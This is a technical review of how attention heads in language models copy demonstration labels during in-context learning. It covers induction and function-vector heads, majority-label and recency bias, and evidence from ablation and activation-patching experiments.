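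When the labels were swapped, attention shifted toward the newly correct label. In Llama's barheads, attention to "foo" fell by 44.4% and attention to "bar" rose by 91.4%. In its fooheads, the changes were −21.8% and +124.8%. What the heads wrote per unit of attention often changed in favor of the old answer. For example, Llama's fooheads wrote "foo" 26.5% more strongly in the prompts where "bar" was correct. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the change in attention is the main reason the prediction switches.

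Applying these percentages to Llama's averages gives a rough idea of what each group of heads responds to. The result is rough because a percentage averaged over heads need not apply exactly to an average weight. When "bar" is correct, the fooheads still put about 0.58 of their attention on "foo" and 0.11 on "bar". The log of the ratio of attention on "foo" to attention on "bar" is 2.76 when "foo" is correct and 1.70 when "bar" is correct. Half the sum of these values, 2.2, is a preference for "foo" whichever label is correct, and half the difference, 0.5, is a shift towards the correct label. For the barheads, the same calculation gives almost no fixed preference and a shift of 0.6. The fooheads therefore seem to select labels mostly by the word itself.

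### Matching the query to the demonstrations

Yu and Ananiadou propose that earlier layers gather the features of each demonstration at its label position and the features of the query at the last position. In the twelve heads, the query and key matrices then measure how well the two sets of features match, and the value-output matrices carry the label. A label whose demonstration resembles the query gets a higher score, so the head copies more of it. Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and key matrices to the two "towers" of a system that learns a similarity measure.

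The last position holds information from the demonstrations as well as the query. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* supposes that it mixes X% of the query with Y% of the nearby demonstrations and Z% of the distant ones. The paper's project page gives an example in which a prompt labels "France" as "bar" and "Cat" as "foo" and asks about "Dog". The mixture contains some of all three words, but it resembles "Cat" more than "France", so the model answers "foo".

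The idea came from a case in GPT-2 Large. In the prompt, "love" and "like" were labelled "bar", "eight" and "two" were labelled "foo", and "one" was left to be labelled. In one head of layer 22, the value-output vectors at the "bar" positions projected to words such as "BAR" and "Barron". The key vector at the label after "love" projected to "kisses" and "goddess", and the one at the label after "two" projected to "three" and "twelve". But "foo" itself ranked first in the projections of the key vectors at both "foo" positions. A head can therefore attend to these positions based on their label as well as their demonstration, which may be how the fooheads favor "foo" in both versions of the prompts.

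Measuring attention to the labels also misses some of the heads that matter. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that help the model recognise the possible labels from heads that help it choose the right one. On SST-2, the top head for recognising labels attended to the demonstration labels, while the top head for choosing between them attended mainly to the query. If the choice of label depends on how such heads process the query, a bias could enter there without visibly changing how another head scores the labels.

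### Majority-label bias from the softmax

Attention scores become weights through the softmax function. If we count only the label positions, label $j$ with score $s_j$ gets the weight

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Suppose that all $n_{\text{foo}}$ "foo" labels have the score $s_{\text{foo}}$ and all $n_{\text{bar}}$ "bar" labels have the score $s_{\text{bar}}$. Adding up the weights for each label and taking the log of the ratio gives

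$$\ln\frac{A_{\text{foo}}}{A_{\text{bar}}} = \ln\frac{n_{\text{foo}}}{n_{\text{bar}}} + s_{\text{foo}} - s_{\text{bar}} .$$

The first term is majority-label bias, which depends only on how many demonstrations have each label. With three "foo" demonstrations, one "bar" and equal scores, "foo" gets 0.75 of the attention and "bar" gets 0.25. If the head copies both labels equally strongly, it favours "bar" only when the score for "bar" is higher by more than ln 3, or about 1.10. An advantage of 0.8 gives "bar" 0.43 of the attention, so the head still favours "foo" even though the "bar" demonstration is the best match. Attention to other words in the prompt reduces both shares but doesn't change their ratio.

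A head that does not distinguish the classes gives all labels similar scores, so its attention to each class depends on how often that label appears in the prompt. Such heads seem to be common. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 3 70B for heads that attend to the labels well above a threshold based on prompt length. More than half of these heads did not reach the corresponding threshold for the correct labels. Cho, Inoue and colleagues attribute majority-label bias to unselective heads copying an average of the labels, although many of these heads attend to the labels only weakly and may contribute little.

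To test the softmax explanation, Yu and Ananiadou removed the last "foo" demonstration from their prompts, leaving two "bar" and one "foo". Averaged over the datasets, attention to "foo" fell in the fooheads and attention to "bar" rose in the barheads, in both models. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the softmax would produce the shift unless the scores themselves changed a lot. With equal scores, removing one of two "foo" labels lowers the "foo" share of attention to the labels from 0.50 to 0.33.

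The simple count may also fail in longer prompts. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula to attention in prompts with 12 demonstrations, then applied it to prompts with 18. The formula overestimated attention to the matching labels in 92–94% of heads. In one Qwen3-4B head, these labels together received 0.18 of the attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine, as if the total were fixed. The ratio above still holds if all the labels share one fixed total, but if each class has its own, a class with more demonstrations gets no extra attention. The prompts had equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, so the results can't show which is the case.

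#### Boosting the rarer label

Yu and Ananiadou's repair takes what the twelve heads copied from the rarer label and adds an extra fraction of it to the final vector. The fraction is 0.03 times the ratio of the two label counts, so for three "foo" and two "bar" it is 4.5% of the heads' existing contribution from "bar". If the attention scores at the labels were equal, the softmax formula would require an extra 50%. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the repair skips the later layers that normally process a head's output.

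They tested it on prompts with two to four demonstrations of each label in random order, always with "foo" as the correct answer, and removed either one "foo" or one "bar". In every case but one (GPT-J on financial news), accuracy fell when a "foo" was missing and rose when a "bar" was missing. The repair reduced the total change in accuracy by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J, but on financial news GPT-J's total change grew from 0.04 to 0.06.

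The GPT-J percentages are fragile because the model's changes were only between 0.03 and 0.08 before the repair, and most of the improvements were one or two hundredths. The test also picks up some recency bias. If a prompt has three of each label in random order, removing one "foo" at random lowers the chance that the prompt ends in "foo" from 50% to 40%. So part of what the repair corrects could be an effect of order.

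### Recency bias from a position term

Recency bias follows from the same formula if scores also rise towards the end of the prompt. Let the score be $s_j = m_j + p_j$, where $m_j$ is the match between the query and demonstration $j$, and $p_j$ grows with position. Suppose the order is foo, foo, bar, bar, with position terms of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If all demonstrations match equally well, each "bar" scores 1.0 higher than the corresponding "foo" because it comes two places later, and the two "bar" labels together get 0.73 of the attention.

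Suppose the "foo" demonstrations match the query better by 0.5. "Bar" still leads by 0.5 and gets 0.62 of the attention. Reordering the same demonstrations as bar, bar, foo, foo makes the head support the opposite answer for the same query. Position now also favors "foo", which leads by 1.5 and gets 0.82 of the attention.

Position can also outweigh a majority, as in Zhao and colleagues' prompt with three Positive demonstrations followed by a Negative one. If all four demonstrations match equally well and the position terms rise by a constant step, the last label outweighs the other three combined once the step exceeds 0.61, a total rise of about 1.8 from the first label to the last. Gao and Gao measured a rise of only 0.5 to 0.85 in the heads that read matching labels in Qwen3-4B, which would not be enough in this example, although GPT-3 may have a steeper gradient.

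*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme reversal. Models saw eight demonstrations with the labels "dog" and "cat", seven of which carried the label opposite to the correct answer. Accuracy was 100% when the one helpful demonstration came last and 0% when it came first, the same as when it was absent. If attention decided the answer, the lone label would need an attention-score advantage of more than ln 7, or about 1.95, over the others. On that assumption, the match alone did not provide this advantage, but the match and a late position together did. Liu did not measure attention in this comparison, so the result shows how strong recency bias can be but does not locate it in any head.

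#### The reversed prompts

Yu and Ananiadou tested the position term by moving the "foo" demonstrations to the front of their prompts and the "bar" demonstrations to the end. They kept the query and each sentence's label the same, so "foo" remained correct. In both models, attention to "foo" in the fooheads fell and attention to "bar" in the barheads rose. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the influence of position inside the twelve heads and recalculated the attention, it fell on nearby labels and rose on distant ones, as a position term predicts, but some difference between the two orders remained.

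This comparison matters because the correct label was also the last one in both versions of the prompts used to find the heads. A head could have scored well either by matching the query to the demonstrations or by always copying the last label, as head 29 in Llama-2 may do. Swapping the words "foo" and "bar" does not separate these explanations, because the correct label still comes last. The shifts of 0.5 and 0.6 calculated above therefore combine matching and recency in unknown proportions.

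The accuracy of 87.6% before any heads were removed has the same problem. On news topics, Llama was 96.6% accurate when "foo" was correct and came last. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 across four orders of the same demonstrations, two ending in "foo" and two in "bar". Four accuracies can only vary this much if at least one is below 30%, so Llama was wrong on most queries in at least one order, even though the demonstrations were the same.

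Selecting heads on these prompts may also have favoured those with a strong recency bias, since copying the last label always helped. The twelve heads may therefore show a position effect whose size is not typical of other heads that read labels. A fairer selection would use both orders and keep heads that support the correct label wherever it appears.

### Why removing the position term helps accuracy less than attention

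To reduce recency bias, Yu and Ananiadou removed the position term from the twelve heads and recalculated their outputs. They compare the method to a shortcut from each head to the final vector. They then measured the standard deviation of accuracy and attention over the four orders.

| | Reduction in spread of accuracy | Reduction in spread of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 23.4% | 40.1% |
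| GPT-J | 10.6% | 37.7% |

About half of GPT-J's improvement in accuracy came from news topics, where the standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.16. On hate speech, the standard deviation fell only from 0.41 to 0.40. "Foo" was also the correct answer in all four orders, so a repair that only strengthened "foo" could reduce the spread by improving the worst orders. Accuracy in each order, tested with each label as the correct answer, would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the spread.

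The paper also leaves out how the position term was calculated. It describes position as part of the vector that enters each layer, which fits GPT-2. In Llama-7B and GPT-J, each head instead rotates its query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. The effect of position in these models depends on the content of the vectors, so there is no single term to subtract. The sum $m_j + p_j$ is therefore a simplification.

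Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining order effect to earlier layers. If the last position takes in more from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones, it will already resemble the nearby ones when the twelve heads compare it with them. Removing the effect of position inside these heads cannot undo that resemblance.

The gap between the two columns is poor evidence for this explanation, however, because accuracy need not change in proportion to attention. In the example above, the better-matching label trailed by 0.5 in one order and led by 1.5 in the other. If the position effect were 40% smaller, the label would trail by 0.1 and lead by 1.1. The difference in attention between the orders would shrink by 37%, close to what Yu and Ananiadou measured, but the head would still support the wrong label in the first order. Accuracy would improve only on queries already close to the boundary.

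About 60% of the spread in attention across orders remained after the repair. If the repair removed all direct influence of position in the twelve heads, that remaining spread must have come from the vectors the heads received, and so from earlier layers.

Measurements in another model, Llama 3 70B, support this. At layer 24, Cho, Inoue and colleagues compared the vectors at the token just before each label, where the model gathers information about the preceding text. Vectors from nearby positions were more alike than vectors from distant ones, even when the texts differed. A head that attends to similar vectors will therefore tend to attend more to the latest demonstrations, even without a position term. Cho, Inoue and colleagues propose this as the cause of recency bias, but they did not measure whether individual heads with more similar inputs also attended more to late labels.

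They also suggest how position might get into these vectors. In layer 2, most heads attended to separators such as colons and line breaks, which could mark how many demonstrations come before each word. That information would become part of the content that later heads compare.

Order effects could also bypass attention to the labels. When Cho, Inoue and colleagues cut all attention from the query's last token to the labels in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 17.9 points without any demonstrations. Some of the benefit of the demonstrations must therefore reach the answer by another route, perhaps through the tokens before earlier labels, where the model has already predicted an answer to each demonstration. More than 1,000 other heads in Llama-7B also kept their position terms in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment.

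Changing how much a model attends to the labels may not remove its bias. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, train models to attend more to correct labels and less to wrong ones. But *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that attention weights do not necessarily reflect the computation behind a prediction, and questions whether they remain a useful measure once training optimises them directly. A head could learn to attend equally to early and late labels while the vectors it copies, or the heads that read its output, still favour the last one.

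## Evidence from removing copying heads

Removing a head is a more direct test of whether it affects the answer than looking at its attention scores. The heads that copy labels could be responsible for the model's few-shot ability, its bias, or both. Most removal experiments measure only accuracy, which depends on both ability and bias.

### How an induction head works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by what it does when a sequence of random tokens repeats. Suppose token B followed token A the first time. When A comes up again, the head must attend to B (prefix matching) and raise B's logit (copying). In small models, this takes two heads in different layers:

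1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at B records that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares its query with the keys at earlier positions. The key at B matches because it contains information about A, so the head attends to B.
3. The head's value-output matrices turn the vector at B into a higher logit for B.

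Matching identical tokens helps little with classification. If every demonstration ends in "Answer: positive" or "Answer: negative" and the query ends in "Answer:", a colon comes before every label. A head that attends only to the tokens after earlier colons therefore cannot distinguish the classes, but it can still produce majority-label bias.

The head has to match by class to choose the right label, as Yu and Ananiadou propose for their twelve heads. Olsson and colleagues found a head like this in a 13-billion-parameter model. They gave it lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to labels of the correct category. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to another category.

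If the other 35% was divided equally among the three wrong labels, each received about 12%. By the softmax formula, a wrong label would then have to be about 5.6 times as common as the right one before the head favoured it. Class matching therefore makes a head less prone to majority-label bias, though a large enough imbalance between labels can still produce it.

The same head also scored 0.94 out of 1 for prefix matching on random tokens. Tests with random tokens can therefore find heads that match by class but can't distinguish them from heads that match only identical tokens.

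### False induction heads

If a head copies the labels of similar demonstrations, wrong labels should make it favor a wrong answer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested this on 14 classification datasets by consistently giving each class the label of another class in the demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with the right labels. In tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations assigned to the query's class, so it was following the false pattern rather than guessing.

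Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. In GPT-J, accuracy with right and wrong demonstrations was similar in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2 7B, it diverged between layers 13 and 17. Zhou and colleagues found two heads within this range, at layer 16. Head 29 favours the last demonstration, and head 19 favours the matching one.

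Halawi and colleagues then set either the attention heads or the MLP layers in the later part of each model to zero. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels | Intact | Without late heads | Without late MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
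| GPT2-XL | right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, late attention heads account for much of the damage from wrong labels, while the MLP layers account for almost none. The pattern is the same but weaker in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads did not help.

#### Removing five heads from GPT-J

To find individual heads, Halawi and colleagues scored how selectively each one attends to the labels of the query's class:

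$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} A_i .$$

Here $A_i$ is the attention from the query to the label of demonstration $i$, $c_i$ is that demonstration's class, $c$ is the query's class and $K$ is the number of labels. They call a head a false induction head if it attends to labels, attends more to those of demonstrations in the query's class, and promotes the false labels it attends to.

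The score selects heads for ability rather than bias. If the classes are equally common, a pure recency head, which always attends to the last label, scores zero on average because the last demonstration belongs to the query's class in only one of $K$ cases. Such a head would therefore not be selected, however strongly it affected the answer.

Halawi and colleagues chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. On that task, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

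Setting the five heads to zero narrowed the gap between accuracy with right labels and accuracy with wrong labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 other datasets. Accuracy with right labels fell by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads hardly improved accuracy with wrong labels. The heads' effect therefore carries over from the toy task to real datasets.

The 38.9% figure is the average of the percentages from all the datasets, so a dataset with a small gap counts as much as one with a large gap. These percentages can be unstable. When half the labels were wrong, removing five random heads more than tripled the gap on one dataset.

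#### Why accuracy with right labels barely falls

Removing a copying head can help when the demonstrations have wrong labels and do little harm when they have correct ones. Suppose the model's knowledge of the label words contributes 1.0 nat towards the correct answer, and a copying head contributes 1.5 nats towards the label of the matching demonstrations. With correct labels, the margin for the correct answer is +2.5 nats. With wrong labels it is −0.5, so the model answers incorrectly. Without the head, the margin is +1.0 in both cases, so the model answers correctly whether or not the labels are right.

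With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the label words don't contribute their 1.0 nat, so removing the head leaves a margin of zero and the model has no basis for choosing. This could explain why Yu and Ananiadou saw such large losses after removing six heads, while Halawi and colleagues saw hardly any with correct labels. Halawi and colleagues also found that when the examples in the prompt were labeled wrongly, stopping GPT-J's computation early gave better than random accuracy on SST-2 with the original label words, but not when they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B".

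The copying heads in this experiment do the same thing whether the demonstration labels are right or wrong, so the damage they cause comes from the demonstrations rather than from a fixed preference for one label. In two-label tasks, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the correct label's probability was above its median over the dataset. This calibration hides any label preference that is the same on every prompt, including any that removing the heads might create. Recency bias can still cause errors, because the demonstrations change from prompt to prompt, but the accuracy score does not separate these errors from others.

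Halawi and colleagues suggest that zero ablation may be one reason a gap remained after the removal, and they recommend replacing each head's output with its average instead.

### Removing 1% or 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used averages and found much larger losses. They studied Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2). As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

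The main tasks used the labels "Foo" and "Bar". In one, the model had to detect whether four letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H". In another, it had to distinguish fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
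| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The repeated-letter task may exaggerate the importance of label copying. A string like "X H X H" is a repeated sequence, so the model may need induction heads to detect the pattern in the query before any label matters. Word pairs avoid this problem. Crosbie and Shutova also never paired a query such as "mango shark" with a demonstration such as "mango monkey", so the model could not solve the task by matching identical words. On this task, removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's score by only 3 points, but removing the top 3% lowered it by 30.

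Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task about subjective and objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, removing the induction heads reduced the benefit by 113%, so the demonstrations made the model slightly less accurate than having none. When "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the usual labels, removing these heads lowered accuracy by around 20 points on all three tasks that Llama could do above chance. This fits the explanation above, since the label words no longer help.

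#### Chance accuracy can hide a label bias

These results show that the removed heads matter for accuracy. When accuracy is near 50%, however, the model may no longer distinguish the classes, or it may answer "Foo" every time even though its margin still varies with the query. For example, margins of +3.0 on "Foo" queries and +1.0 on "Bar" queries both produce the answer "Foo", but subtracting their average of 2.0 would make every answer correct.

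Crosbie and Shutova do not report how often the model gave each label, so their results do not rule out a new label bias like the one in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment. They also balanced the classes in their demonstrations, so their prompts were not designed to reveal majority-label bias.

Crosbie and Shutova replaced a head's output with its average over long texts made from ordinary English sentences, not over few-shot prompts. This probably removes most of what the head normally writes about the labels, including any constant preference for one of them, which an average over few-shot prompts would have kept.

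#### Blocking the induction pattern

Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one, including the labels. In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 58.7% on repeated letters and from 99.4% to 82.2% on word pairs. Much of the damage from removing the heads comes from losing this attention pattern.

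In InternLM2, blocking the pattern reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed. This may be because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a blocked head has to attend to something else and copies irrelevant information from there, whereas a removed head only contributes its average output.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Heads can also use the labels without copying them. A function-vector head writes a summary of the task, such as "give the capital of this country", which later layers can apply to the query. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared such heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

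They identified function-vector heads by an intervention. They first shuffled the labels in a prompt so that its demonstrations no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

$$S = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

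Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads on the two measures did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the measures are correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed 1% to 20% of the heads in each model (about 10 to 205 heads in Pythia 6.9B) by replacing their outputs with averages over the task prompts. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

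Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large loss. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects. The main findings also held when they replaced a removed head's output with zero or with the output of another head.

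#### Reconciling the results

Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, this measure depended more on induction heads, while few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads.

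This cannot explain the difference from Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads is a better explanation, since Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude heads with high function-vector scores from removal. They also used classification tasks, where the correct answer is usually a label already in the prompt. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), whose tasks include finding a country's capital and forming plurals. Induction heads can't copy an answer that isn't in the prompt, so they have less chance to help on these tasks.

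Blocking attention to the labels cannot isolate the effect of copying either, because it would also disrupt the formation of a task summary. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the heads with the highest causal effect in GPT-J attend most strongly to the demonstrations' outputs. Only some of these heads also behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens.

The distinction between copying and summarising may matter less for bias than it seems. A head that builds its summary mostly from the latest demonstrations could also make the answer depend on the order of the demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt did not test this, because they measured accuracy and how much prediction improves over a text, not which label the model favours.

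A head may also get a high function-vector score without helping much to choose between labels. In a two-label task, its average output is the same for every query, so it does not contain the answer to any particular query. That output might raise both labels above the rest of the vocabulary, which would increase the probability of the correct answer but leave the margin between the labels unchanged.

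*From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes prompts that could help separate these mechanisms, because copying a similar example gives one answer and applying the mappings in the prompt gives another. Comparing the scores of the two answers shows which process the model favours. Accuracy on ordinary prompts is less useful for this because both processes often give the correct answer.

### Training with less copying

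Removing heads from a trained model shows what that model relies on, but not what it could have learned without them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore trained models with less incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, omits the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens in their training text.

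The training sharply reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model with one billion parameters repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal alone does not explain the drop. By the end of training, after 19,900 steps, the HAPAX model's repetition accuracy was still 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

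Şahin and colleagues then tested the models with five demonstrations on 34 tasks that require more than copying from the input. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the demonstrations' labels. In a second test, the researchers excluded all demonstrations whose label matched the correct answer to the query. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

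| Tasks | Model | Correct answer allowed in demonstrations | Correct answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Ordinary | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| All 34 | HAPAX | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| 3 sentence-level tasks | Ordinary | 39.2 | 4.7 |
| 3 sentence-level tasks | HAPAX | 9.4 | 18.1 |

The ordinary model depends heavily on seeing the correct answer among the demonstrations. On the three sentence-level tasks, its accuracy fell by 34.5 points when the answer was missing. These three tasks account for more than half of its average loss over all 34 tasks. The model probably chooses among the labels in the prompt, which resembles majority-label bias, but accuracy alone does not show which wrong answers it gave.

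The HAPAX model has the opposite problem. Its accuracy on these tasks roughly doubled when the correct answer was absent from the demonstrations, which suggests that it tends not to repeat a label it has just seen. Its heads show a similar pattern. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six suppressed the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. This tendency would be a serious handicap in ordinary few-shot classification, where the answer is usually one of the labels in the prompt. When the answer could appear in the demonstrations, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 9.4%, against 39.2% for the ordinary model.

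A model can still learn from demonstrations with much less copying, though not equally well on every kind of task. Function-vector heads developed under HAPAX and remained important for accuracy. The main comparison used one training run for each method, but two further runs under a different computing setup and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### How other heads compensate

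A model trained without certain heads has thousands of steps to develop alternatives to them. A model that loses a head after training cannot learn a replacement, but its remaining parts can still hide the effect of the removal. Olsson and colleagues warn that this can happen when two heads do similar work, because the final normalisation rescales the remaining output.

Suppose two heads each write 3 units towards the last label, and the rest of the final vector has length 4 and is at right angles to them. The vector's length is $\sqrt{6^2+4^2}$, or about 7.2, so after normalisation the push towards the last label is 6/7.2, or 0.83. With one head removed, it is 3/5, or 0.60, and with both removed, it is zero. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the push by 0.23, which suggests a combined contribution of 0.46, but removing both lowers it by 0.83. This difference arises entirely because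 removing one head shortens the vector, so normalisation divides the other head's unchanged output by a smaller number.

A recency head could seem unimportant when removed because another head also copies the last label. Random controls do not rule this out because they test only whether the chosen heads matter more than others, not whether the remaining heads can replace them.

Copying appears to be spread across many heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who pruned heads starting with the weakest copiers. The total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, so even weak copiers contributed. Halawi and colleagues likewise found that removing 15, 35 or 75 heads from GPT-J improved performance on their toy task with wrong labels more than removing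 five did.

Larger models may have more alternatives to induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a synthetic sequence task, accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models, while the largest lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing equal numbers of other heads had little effect. The largest model may already have had other mechanisms working alongside its induction heads, or its later layers may have compensated for their removal.

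## Evidence from swapping activations between matched prompts

Removing a head deletes its entire output, so the change in the answer does not show which part mattered. Activation patching between matched prompts can narrow this down.

Gao and Gao combined patching with ablation to trace few-shot prediction from the labels in the prompt to the final answer. In Qwen3-4B, they found a large group of heads that copy labels and a smaller group that lowers the score of the label shown last. Removing the smaller group made the model more confident in the correct answer on average but also worsened recency bias. The paper is a preprint, and its main results cover choices between two labels for short sentences, with at most twelve demonstrations.

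### Matched prompts and controls

One of the prompts has four demonstrations. A sentence about an omelette has the label "foo", praise for a film and praise for a book both have "bar", and a sentence about pancakes has "foo". The query is about a steak, so the correct answer is "foo".

One matched prompt replaces the pancake sentence with a film review, so the last "foo" follows a sentence of the wrong class. Others exchange the two labels throughout or replace the query with one from the other class. As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length. This moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the model responds much more to the sentence's class than to its wording.

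For ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average over the prompt set. They compared each group of heads with equally many random heads from the same layers, and tested each group on newly drawn prompts not used to choose it. This guards against selecting heads by chance, but the new prompts came from the same pools of sentences, so it does not test other tasks.

Mean ablation suits recency bias better than label-name bias, because a head's average output keeps any constant preference for one label. Results also depend on which prompts supply the replacement values. In a separate test, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the output of all others at the answer position. They first took replacement values from prompts with different label words, or with the same words swapped, which shifted some results by up to a nat in either direction. When they corrected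 this by matching the labels, one result for SmolLM3-3B reversed.

### From the label positions to the answer

In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, information about the demonstrations reaches the answer in four main steps:

1. About twenty heads in layers 10–23 copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label. The "foo" after the pancake sentence now carries information about food.
2. Heads at the final position work out the class of the query. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, account for 40% of the effect of changing the query's class, compared with less than 4% for random pairs.
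3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the classes stored at the label positions, and copy the labels that match.
4. Heads and MLP layers near the end of the model turn what the readers have copied into a preference for one label.

Patching separates the information that directs a reader's attention (the keys) from the information it copies (the values). Gao and Gao patched the two separately at the label positions for eight readers. When the twin's labels were exchanged, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, and patching the keys moved it by +0.56. When a demonstration's sentence had changed class, patching the keys moved the margin by −0.55, and patching the values moved it by only +0.10. These results support Yu and Ananiadou's matching account more strongly than attention scores alone do, because the interventions change the answer.

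Gao and Gao measured how much passes through the readers by replacing the outputs of twenty of them with those from a matched prompt whose correct answer is the other label. These outputs accounted for about 60% of the difference between the prompts. A quarter to a third of the readers' effect passed through later attention heads, about 40% passed through late MLP layers, and the rest went directly to the output.

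#### Prompts in which no label repeats

The readers work properly only when at least one label occurs twice. Qwen3-4B gave the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% with six. When four demonstrations all had different labels, one of the strongest readers put 0.91 of its attention on the first token of the prompt, and so copied almost nothing from the labels. A signal at the answer position controls whether the readers attend to the labels, and adding it to a prompt without repeated labels moved their attention back to them.

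This makes it hard to compare the readers with the heads that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2, because their experiment used one positive and one negative demonstration. Qwen3-4B's readers would respond only weakly to the labels in such a prompt. Other models may depend less on repetition. Llama-3.2-3B gave a label on 67% of prompts whose labels were all different, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

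### The readers' preference for recent labels

Gao and Gao measured a rise of 0.5 to 0.85 nats in the readers' attention scores. If the first and last demonstrations match the query equally well, this rise gives the last label 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first.

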